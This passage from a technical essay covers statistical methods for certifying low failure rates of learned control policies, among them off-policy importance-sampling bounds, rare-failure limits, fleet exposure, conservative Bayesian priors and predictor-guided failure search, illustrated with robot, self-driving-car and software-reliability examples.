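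Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose the robot overheats if it goes forward in all 20 steps and never fails otherwise. The new policy fails in 12% of its episodes, and the logging policy fails in one episode out of 1,048,576. An evaluator who ran the new policy for 24 episodes would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but would need 3.1 million logged episodes for the same chance.

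The two policies must be even more similar when episodes are longer. Over 1,000 steps, a policy that goes forward with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5 has an average squared weight of 10. Whether the robot hits something at step 5 depends on its first five actions, so the evaluator can ignore the later ratios, which reduces the average squared weight from 19,800 to about 12. This method, called per-decision importance sampling, helps most when harm occurs early.

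### Truncation and lower bounds on return

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for computing a lower confidence bound on a new policy's average return from weighted returns. The wide range of weighted returns makes this difficult. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both depend on the largest possible weighted return, which can be in the billions even if no logged episode comes close to it.

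Thomas and colleagues' solution is to truncate the weighted returns. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a weighted return X is never negative, and replace X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Truncation can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average of Y is also a lower bound on the average of X. To bound the average of Y, they subtract the empirical Bernstein margin, with c as the range, from the sample mean of Y. The bound is loose if c is too large, because the margin grows with c, or too small, because truncation then lowers the average too much. The threshold must not depend on the data used in the bound, so they choose it using a twentieth of the log and compute the bound on the rest.

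They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Across 100,000 logged episodes of at most 20 steps each, the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, and the largest possible was above a billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound on average return |
|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.154 |
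| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since returns cannot be negative here, the last two bounds are useless. Anderson's bound does better because its lower bound depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. The best threshold was around 100.

A second experiment used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, fitted to real data. The policy chose up to 20 advertisements per visitor, and the return was the number of clicks. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode, and the new one earned about 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 with 2 million logged episodes, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million. Thomas and colleagues then ran the new policy for a million episodes. Combining these with the 5 million logged episodes gave a bound of about 0.081 (the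 paper prints 0.81, evidently an error).

These are large numbers even for a busy website. If clicks are roughly independent, an ordinary empirical Bernstein bound would reach 0.077 after about 36,000 episodes of running the new policy. Reaching it from the log took more than fifty times as many episodes, although the two policies performed similarly. The advantage of using the log was that no visitor saw the new policy before there was evidence that it was better.

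### Upper bounds on cost

The same truncation is dangerous in a safety test, which needs an upper bound on cost or failure. Suppose the robot now overheats whenever it goes forward at least 18 times. The new policy fails in 68% of its episodes. Failures are rare in the log, but each has a weight of at least 1,574, which brings the weighted average up to 0.68. If the evaluator truncates the weights at 10, the average falls to 0.002. With a million logged episodes, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4%, far below the true failure rate of 68%.

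Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, explain this problem and repair it by shifting the variable. Let C be an episode's cost and m the highest possible cost. Because weights average 1,

E_π[C] = m − E_b[ W·(m − C) ]

The quantity W·(m − C) is never negative, so the evaluator can truncate it and compute a lower bound on its average. Subtracting that lower bound from m gives a valid upper bound on the expected cost. When the cost only records whether an episode failed, m = 1 and the method counts weighted successes instead of weighted failures. Truncation then underestimates the policy's success rate, which errs on the side of caution.

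This caution requires many episodes, because successes are common and each one has a random weight. If no logged episode fails and the average squared weight is 10, reducing the 95% margin to 0.05 takes about 9,700 logged episodes, even under a normal approximation. With direct testing, 59 episodes without a failure can certify a failure probability of at most 5%.

The evaluator can certify the new policy with fewer episodes if the weights can be limited in advance. If no weight can exceed w, the new policy's failure probability is at most w times the logging policy's, provided that the logging policy can produce every episode the new one can. The evaluator can then bound the logging policy's failure probability by counting failures in the logged episodes. With w = 10, 598 clean logged episodes certify p ≤ 0.05 at 95% confidence. To keep w at 10 over 20 steps, however, the robot's new policy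 could go forward with a probability of at most 0.56 at each step, instead of 0.9. With the 0.9 policy, w is 127,482, and the same certificate would take about 7.6 million clean episodes.

Weighting also corrects only averages, so the weighted costs of logged episodes have the right mean for the new policy but not the right spread. To bound the variance of a policy's return, Chandak and colleagues therefore weight the squared returns separately and subtract the product of two estimates of the mean, each from a different half of the log. Estimating the chance of exceeding a budget is simpler because that chance is already the average of an indicator that is 1 when the cost is over budget and 0 otherwise.

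### What approximate bounds save, and when they err

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the truncation bound as the safety test in a learning algorithm and compares it with two "semi-safe" alternatives, Student's t-test and a bootstrap that corrects for skew.

The approximate bounds need much less data than the exact ones. On Mountain Car, the exact method could find an improvement with 900 logged episodes, or 400 when cross-validation limited how far the new policy could move from the old one. The bootstrap, an approximate method, could find one with as few as 50. Across three problems (Mountain Car, a small grid and website advertising), none of the methods accepted a bad policy in more than 0.6% of cases, although the tests allowed 5%.

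Limiting how far the policy moves helps because the weights grow quickly as the new policy departs from the old one. If the robot's new policy moves only halfway, going forward with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the average squared weight over 20 steps drops from 19,800 to 19. Thomas and colleagues also describe an incremental algorithm that makes several smaller changes and uses each accepted policy to collect the next batch of data. The log gradually becomes more like the data that the policies under test would produce. With 200 episodes on Mountain Car, the algorithm reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with about 0.6 when the whole log came from the initial policy. However, each acceptance involves another test, so a guarantee for the whole sequence has to divide δ among the tests.

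The error rates are low partly because the bound is a lower bound on return. Most weighted returns are near zero and a few are huge, so a sample that misses the huge ones has too low an average. This error makes a lower bound more cautious, although Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only a tendency.

Missing the huge values is dangerous when computing an upper bound on failures. If the log for the robot that overheats after 18 forward steps has 1,000 episodes, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains such a failure. Every weighted failure is then zero, so the t-test and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of exactly zero, even though the policy being evaluated fails in 68% of its episodes. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5% is therefore wrong at least 82% of the time. Counting weighted successes instead avoids this particular problem.

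Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) report a related problem in *Bootstrapping with Models*. In their preliminary experiments, bootstrap bounds were overconfident unless they first rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step, so its raw returns are negative. When most importance weights are tiny, they pull the estimate towards zero, which is an excellent score on that scale. After rescaling, zero is the worst score, so the same pull no longer makes the policy look better than it is.

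### Estimators with added assumptions

Several other estimators reduce the influence of large weights. The self-normalised estimator divides the sum of weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimate = Σ W·R / Σ W

The weighted importance sampling estimate always stays within the range of the logged returns, and it usually varies much less than the ordinary importance sampling estimate. But it is biased towards the logging policy when there are few data. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the return that the logging policy earned. As the log grows, the estimate moves towards the new policy's true value. Hanna and colleagues consider this bias harmless if the only question is whether the new policy is better than the old one. It matters for an absolute safety limit, because the existing policy is often quite safe, and a small log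 then makes a dangerous replacement look safe too.

Kuzborskij and colleagues proved a lower bound for the self-normalised estimator that holds at any sample size and needs no truncation. It applies to single decisions, where each situation has exactly one correct action. In 100 simulated logs for each confidence level, the bound never exceeded the true value. A competing method whose guarantee holds only for very large samples erred more often than it should have when δ was small. Kuzborskij and colleagues also used the bound to choose among three policies, and with 5,000 samples they chose the best one in all ten trials. They leave sequences of decisions to future work, so the bound does not yet cover a robot's episodes.

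A doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts returns. For a single decision it is

estimate = v̂(s) + W·( R − q̂(s, a) )

where q̂(s, a) is the predicted return for the logged action and v̂(s) is the average prediction over the actions that the new policy would choose. If the predictions are good, the large weights multiply only small errors. If they are bad, the correction term still removes the bias on average, as long as the logging probabilities are right. Hanna and colleagues combine a self-normalised version for whole episodes, which reintroduces some bias in small samples, with the bootstrap. However, a model learned from a log without failures will predict no failures. The errors are then zero as well, and so is the estimated failure probability.

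One can also skip the weights, learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, and run the new policy in that model. This assumes that the model class contains something close to the true dynamics and that the log covers the situations the new policy will reach. On Mountain Car, this method and the doubly robust one gave tighter bounds than weighting alone, and their error rates were well below the permitted 5% except when the log had only two episodes.

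In another task, where a simulated point had to steer around cliffs, Hanna and colleagues deliberately used the wrong type of model. The model-based bound settled at the wrong value, and more data did not correct it. The bound happened to be too low, which is safe for a lower bound on return, but a different modelling error could have made it too high. They derived a limit on the possible bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice. They recommend exact methods where safety must be strictly guaranteed and data are sufficient.

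Recent work tries to evaluate policies from very few episodes. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a policy's expected future reward depends on only a few of the many variables that describe a state, and that each of these contributes a separate smooth term. Under this assumption, a few long episodes can substitute for many short ones. The paper also assumes that distant parts of an episode are nearly independent, so one long episode provides many almost separate observations.

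One simulation used 20 to 50 episodes of 20 to 40 steps, with up to 100 state variables, and the method's estimates had a small bias throughout. In another, a cart had to balance a pole, and 76 of the 80 variables were pure noise. The method remained stable there even though its assumption of separate terms was false. In one setting where the true value was 33.5, a competing method without the sparsity assumption had a typical error of 358.

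This could save a lot of data when choosing which policy to test next. It does not certify a policy, because the error bounds contain constants that Zhao and colleagues do not specify, so an evaluator cannot calculate the bounds' values. The bounds also limit the error in expected reward, not the probability of a failure.

### Actions the logging policy never took

In all of these methods, evidence about an action comes from episodes that contain it. The support condition requires that the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same state. Suppose the new policy takes a shortcut in 5% of its episodes, the logging policy never takes it, and the shortcut always ends in a crash. If there are no other failures, the log contains no crashes, and the average of W·F is zero however many episodes are logged.

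Thomas and colleagues prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that, if returns are never negative, actions the logging policy never takes can only lower the average weighted return. A lower bound on return therefore stays valid without the support condition. The same argument protects an evaluator who counts weighted successes. In this example the weights average 0.95, so the estimated success rate is at most 95% and the unexplored 5% counts as failure. The estimate would be the same if the shortcut were perfectly safe, because the log contains no data on it. Self-normalisation removes this protection, because dividing by the sum of the weights turns 0.95 back into 1 and the estimated failure probability returns to zero.

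An average weight well below 1 is a useful warning sign, but it does not identify the cause. In the 20-step example the support condition holds, yet most logs of 1,000 episodes would still have an average weight below 1 because they lack the rare episodes with large weights. An average close to 1 does not prove support either, since a few large weights can make up for the missing ones by chance. The evaluator can check the condition directly only by comparing the two policies' action probabilities. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that their own method needs the logging policy to explore the relevant actions and states, and that longer episodes cannot make up for missing coverage.

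Deterministic policies are an extreme case. If the new policy always goes forward, any logged episode that contains a turn has a weight of zero, so only one episode in 1,048,576 counts. If the logging policy is deterministic, the log shows only what happened after the actions that policy chose. Hanna and colleagues recommend a model-based method when the new policy is deterministic, and consider a deterministic logging policy a problem for every method.

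The logging probabilities must also be correct. A program that chooses advertisements can record the probability of each choice, but a doctor does not record the probability of choosing each treatment. The evaluator can estimate these probabilities from the records, but Chandak and colleagues note that the estimates may bias the result, and they consider their methods unsuitable for hard guarantees in that case. Small errors also compound over the steps of an episode. If the recorded probability of each logged action is 5% too low, every ratio is about 5% too high, and after 20 steps the weight is 2.8 times too large.

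Finally, the bounds assume that the logged episodes happened as recorded. Ozisik and Thomas analysed in 2020 how corrupted data can defeat safety tests of this kind. A single invented success with a weight of 127,482, added to 100,000 genuine episodes, would raise the estimated success rate by 1.27, more than the whole range of possible values. Truncating the weights at 100 limits the effect of each false episode to 0.001, but fifty of them could still add 0.05.

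## What remains unguaranteed for rare failure states

A bound on p limits the average failure rate over all the situations that episodes contain. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 episodes without a failure, so the bound is p ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the target appears in a narrow gap between two hazards in 0.1% of episodes, the robot reaches this gap only about three times. The zero-failure formula with n = 3 then gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, on its chance of failing there, at the same confidence level.

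A robot that always fails in the gap and never fails elsewhere has p = 0.001, so it meets this tolerance exactly. The evaluator will usually catch the problem, since a single visit to the gap reveals it, but in about 5% of 3,000-episode evaluations the robot never visits the gap.

### Overall and state-conditional guarantees

Let q be the share of episodes that reach a particular state, and f the chance that such an episode fails. These episodes alone contribute q·f to the failure probability, so if p is at most U, then

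f ≤ U / q

With U = 0.001, the robot fails in at most 1% of the episodes that reach a state with q = 10%, and in at most 10% of those that reach a state with q = 1%. For a state with q = 0.1% or less, the limit is 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing about those episodes.

Showing that f is at most 1% in the gap takes 299 safe visits, or about 299,000 ordinary episodes. If the evaluator can start the simulator with the target already in the gap, 299 episodes are enough, but they have to know that the gap matters. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes typical failures of robots and drones as unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings, which are hard to list in advance.

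Formal verification can give guarantees for every state in a region, however rarely episodes reach it. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must never choose to go forward, whatever the sensor noise within a set limit. A verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs for all such inputs at once. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a faster approximate calculation may be too coarse to show whether the policy is safe. The result also covers only a single decision, so to show that a whole episode stays safe, the verifier needs a model of how the surroundings respond.

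### What a clean record leaves open

Some failures are too rare to appear in the evaluation. The bound limits their total probability, but that total may be spread across many separate weaknesses. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Suppose a policy has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each of which causes a failure in one episode in a million. Then the failure probability per episode, p, is about 0.001, and 3,000 episodes will show an average of three failures, almost certainly from different weaknesses. If the developer completely fixes three of the weaknesses, 99.7% of the failure probability remains.

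The bound also covers kinds of failure that nobody has seen, provided the failure signal would record them, but it doesn't identify them. An operator who knows that a robot sometimes stalls on a ramp can post someone there, but can't prepare in this way for the unknown failures included in a 0.1% failure probability.

A record with no failures contains no information about severity either, because there is no damage to measure. Even a few failures provide little information. If the robot fails three times and each failure is a light scrape, the evaluator can use the same calculation as for the three visits to the gap, and can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of failures are worse than a scrape.

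### The Good–Turing estimate

An evaluator can estimate how often future episodes will contain a kind of situation that the test has missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, N₁:

estimated probability of an unseen kind = N₁ / n

Suppose the evaluator sorts 1,000 episodes by the most difficult layout the robot met in each and finds 40 kinds of layout, 6 of which appeared only once. The estimate is 6/1,000, so about 0.6% of future episodes should contain a layout not among those 40.

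A kind with probability q stays unseen for n episodes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of unseen kinds is the sum of q(1 − q)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is the sum of nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the sum of q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly larger than the first sum, so the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, slightly overestimates the total probability of unseen kinds on average.

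An evaluator can use N₁, the number of layouts seen exactly once, to judge whether the test has covered most of the variety in the test distribution. If N₁ is still large, more episodes will keep turning up new layouts. N₁ doesn't show which layouts are missing or whether the robot would fail in them. If all 1,000 episodes were free of failures, the failure probability p is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If unseen layouts make up 0.6% of future episodes, as estimated, the robot could still fail in half of those episodes.

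The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides situations into kinds. If every robot position to the nearest millimetre counts as a different kind, all 1,000 episodes are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "open floor" and "hazards nearby", the estimate is probably zero. Applying the method to kinds of failure is worse, because a record without failures has N₁ = 0 and gives an estimate of zero, which is the same defect the Wald interval has.

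To certify an upper bound on the probability of an unlisted layout, the evaluator can fix the sorting rule and the list of 40 kinds, then run 1,000 fresh episodes and count those whose layout is not on the list. If there are six, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

### From one episode to a fleet

Even a tolerance of 0.001 per episode can allow many failures across a fleet. If 100 robots each run 30 episodes a day, they complete a million in about eleven months. A certificate of p ≤ 0.001 permits an average of 1,000 failures over that time, or three a day. The true number may be much lower. With a uniform prior, 2,995 clean episodes would give an estimate of about 330 failures in the same million.

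If m episodes are independent, the chance of at least one failure among them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Failure probability p | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes | Expected failures in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | over 99.99% | practically 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% | practically 100% | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | 1 |

An operator who wants at most a 10% chance of any failure in m episodes, with 95% confidence, needs about 28m test episodes without a failure. A Bayesian calculation by Littlewood and Strigini gives a smaller but still large multiple. If an observer starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance and a system runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t + t₀). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again without a failure, and a 90% chance of survival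 requires a test nine times as long as the planned use.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of at least one failure in n episodes, is wrong when failures share a cause. Suppose 1,000 robots run the same policy, each completes one episode a day, and each episode has a probability p = 0.001 of failure. If failures are independent, there is one a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose every failure comes from interference with a positioning signal that all the robots use, and that this interference happens on one day in 1,000, when it makes every robot fail. Both p and the average number of failures a day are unchanged. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure on a given day, but the true chance is 0.1%. Assuming independence also greatly understates the chance of many failures on the same day. An evaluator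 who ran 3,000 test episodes on a single day would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures.

For the same reason, adding a backup policy may help less than expected. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three versions of a program that vote on an output once a second. Each version has a one-in-a-million chance of error on each output. If the errors are independent, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

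Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version errs, another is more likely to err too. Two neural networks trained in the same simulator could well share difficult states.

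### Results on infeasible amounts of testing

Butler and Finelli's main calculation concerns a system required to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. They assume that the tester treats the program as a black box and that its probability of failure per input is constant. A program that just meets the requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

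Removing faults during the test does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates fell steadily as testers removed faults. Even if that trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern at ordinary levels of reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times the mean time to failure, because the common faults appeared first. Each repair could also introduce a new fault.

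These numbers are for testing that runs no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli consider the case where every test takes 0.1 seconds. A system that receives ten inputs a second in use then needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They doubt that real systems benefit much from faster testing, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer.

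Simulated episodes are closer to the favourable case. If an episode takes 0.1 seconds to simulate and the simulator detects failures automatically, running the 3.0 million failure-free episodes needed for ε = 10⁻⁶ takes about three and a half days on one machine. The resulting bound applies only to episodes drawn from the simulator.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The calculation treats each mile as an episode and assumes that a car's failure rate per mile is constant and that the human rate is known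 exactly.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is at most the human rate, with no failure in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is below the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the mileages in the last row, the car has an 80% chance of passing. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, the test for deaths would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because officials undercount injuries and crashes, and because human driving keeps getting safer.

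Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises this model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the normal distribution when crash counts are low. The 275 million figure comes from the binomial formula, so it doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The objection matters more for large improvements. If a car's true injury rate is half the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 16 million miles to show that it is lower than the human rate. Only about six injuries would be expected over that distance, but Kalra and Paddock reserve the normal approximation for more than 30 events.

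Larger fleets have made it practical to test over much longer distances. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) puts the total for the same project, now called Waymo, at more than 20 million miles on public roads. That was enough for some claims about injuries, but only a fourteenth of the 275 million miles needed for the simplest claim about deaths. A fleet of 10,000 cars on Kalra and Paddock's schedule would drive that distance in 46 days. A company can therefore collect the evidence once it has a large fleet in service, but by then the public has already borne the risk. Combining the miles to support a single claim also requires the cars' failure rate to stay the same, which is doubtful when the software keeps changing.

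### What prior evidence can replace

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a feasible test can justify trust in a very low failure rate only if the evaluator already had strong reasons to believe in that rate. In one of their examples, an observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the higher figure from the start. Conservative Bayesian inference makes this dependence on prior belief explicit. The evaluator states only the part of their prior belief they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution that fits it.

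Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a statement of the form "we are θ confident that the failure rate is at most g". Here g is a design goal well below the tolerance ε. If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts all of the probability θ at g and the rest just above ε. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that p ≤ ε after n clean miles or episodes:

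confidence = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ ]

If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a car's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers, the conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With only 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million. In the Bayesian results, 95% is the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, given the prior and the test miles.

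The same formula works for the robot. With ε = 0.001 and g = 0.0001, it gives these numbers for 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 clean episodes without a prior:

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

In the last row, the 830 episodes raise the confidence only from 90% to 95%. The method also cannot support a bound tighter than g, however long the test runs, because the evaluator has stated no reason to believe in one.

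A failure during the test can increase the required mileage far more with a prior than without one. Zhao and colleagues also assume a minimum failure rate, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ at this minimum, because a death would be extremely unlikely at that rate. By their formula, one death raises the requirement under the 90% prior from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The ordinary binomial bound requires about 435 million miles after one death.

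The prior confidence therefore has to come from evidence that others can check. Zhao and colleagues suggest first asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini show that confidence based on such a record grows slowly. If a development method has succeeded in all n past uses and the observer started from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence takes eight successes. For the cars, each success would also need proof, and showing from road miles alone that one earlier model met the goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

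A simple safety device is a more promising source of confidence. Many self-driving cars have a separate subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop. If it uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it with established methods, and simulated runs without failures can add to the confidence. For the robot, this might be a circuit that cuts the motors when a sensor detects a hazard. However, its record with one policy may not carry over to the next, because its performance depends on the situations the policy creates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that this kind of inference could make testing self-driving cars feasible if confidence in them is already relatively high.

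The calculation also assumes that miles are independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to evaluators who doubt this assumption. Surprisingly, a few failures can allow confidence to approach 100% as testing continues, probably because a failure followed by many successes shows that the tests do not all repeat the same outcome.

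### When a rare failure is acceptable

People accept rare failures in cars, surgery and medicine, and demanding none would rule out all three. It is more reasonable to compare the risk of using a machine with the risk of doing without it. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable machine could reduce risk because human surgeons also fail and a robot may be able to operate where they cannot.

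The acceptable probability of failure depends on how bad a failure is. If p = 0.0001 per delivery, a million deliveries lead to 100 failures on average. At $50 in repairs each, the total of $5,000 is trivial, but hardly any operator would continue if each failure broke somebody's leg. A test with no failures provides no evidence of how severe one would be, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the robot's weight and top speed.

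How low a failure rate must be also depends on exposure. Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Where so low a rate cannot be demonstrated, designers can add other safeguards so that safety does not depend on it. British nuclear guidelines at the time ruled out assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Without a prior, demonstrating a probability of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure.

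The average failure rate across the fleet can be low even if the robot fails often for a few people. If the robot always fails in homes with a mirrored wall, and one home in 1,000 has one, then p is 0.001 across all homes, but the families with mirrored walls see a failure every time.

The argument for accepting rare failures is weakest when someone can provoke them. Under the test distribution, the target is in the narrow gap once in 1,000 episodes. Anyone who discovers that the robot always fails there can put the target there every time, raising the failure probability from 0.001 to 1. With a language model, a prompt that users would otherwise type once in a million conversations can become common as soon as somebody posts it online. For any state that people can bring about on purpose, the evaluator needs a bound on f, the chance of failure once the policy is in that state.

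## Reaching rarer failures by directed search or added assumptions

Showing that a policy fails at most once in a million episodes takes about three million random episodes without a failure, which is infeasible for many life-critical systems. An evaluator who can't run that many can choose test episodes in which a failure is more likely, or assume something about the policy or its environment that makes each episode more informative.

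Finding a failure is a different task from estimating how often failures occur. Suppose a tester sets up 10,000 difficult layouts by hand and the robot gets through all of them. If such layouts make up 1% of the test distribution, the robot could still fail at any rate in the other 99%. Finding a failure would prove only that p is above zero, since that layout might come up just once in a billion episodes. To get a bound on p from chosen episodes, the evaluator has to know how much more likely each layout was in the search than in the test distribution, and correct for the difference.

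### Searching with a failure predictor

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) worked on both tasks in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using two types of simulated agent. One drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid that starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls over. They trained five agents of each type. The humanoid agents trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median one failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Even if an evaluator tested that agent on 300,000 random episodes, more than it had trained on, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 1/110,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 6.5%.

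A faster search needs a predictor f(x), which estimates the chance of failure from a starting condition x. The final agent fails too rarely to provide the training data, since 300,000 of its episodes would contain only about three failures. Uesato and colleagues instead used episodes already produced during the agent's training, so they needed no extra ones. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the random noise that agents add to their actions to explore made falls even more common. The predictor receives the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise, and learns which combinations led to a failure.

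This works if the earlier versions failed in similar ways to the final one. If an earlier version fell 1,000 times as often from every pose, a predictor trained on it could overestimate the final version's chance of falling by a factor of 1,000 and still rank the poses correctly, and the search uses only the ranking. For the humanoid, the search draws 10,000 random poses, runs the agent from the pose with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. For the car, it draws 1,000 tracks each time.

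| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random search | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random search | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with predictor (including its training) | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Running the predictor takes much less computation than simulating an episode, so it is worth screening more candidates. Screening 100,000 poses per round reduced the median for the humanoid from 33 episodes to 11, while screening only 1,000 raised it to 173.

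Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle all of those starting poses but still fell from others. A developer who sees a policy pass every known failure case therefore learns little about the failures that remain.

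### From a search to a failure rate

If f were exact, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent from the single most dangerous pose until it fell. But this would provide no information about any other pose. To estimate p, Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions from a distribution Q that favours dangerous ones, and multiply each failure by an importance weight:

estimate of p = (1/n) · Σ W(x) · F, with W(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

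Here P(x) is the probability of x under the test distribution, and F is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The weight is a single ratio because only the choice of starting condition has changed, so it doesn't grow with the length of the episode. Weights for logged episodes, by contrast, are products over every step.

The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every starting condition from which the policy might fail. How much it varies depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) over all x, which is smallest when

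Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x)

In practice, the evaluator draws a starting condition x from the test distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only from the conditions they keep. Each failure from x counts as Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over the test distribution. The evaluator can compute Z from many draws without running the agent.

Suppose the robot's predicted chance of failure is 25% when the target is in the narrow gap, which happens in 0.1% of layouts, and one in a million otherwise. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, so the evaluator is 500 times as likely to keep a gap layout as any other. About a third of the test episodes then have the target in the gap. To correct for this, each failure there counts as 0.003 of a failure, and each failure elsewhere as 1.5. If the predictions are right, the overall failure probability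 p is about 0.00025, and this test measures it as precisely as a random test with 115 times as many episodes.

Using f instead of its square root would put 99.6% of the test episodes in the gap, and each failure outside the gap would count as 251 failures. The estimate would be no more precise than one from a random test of the same size.

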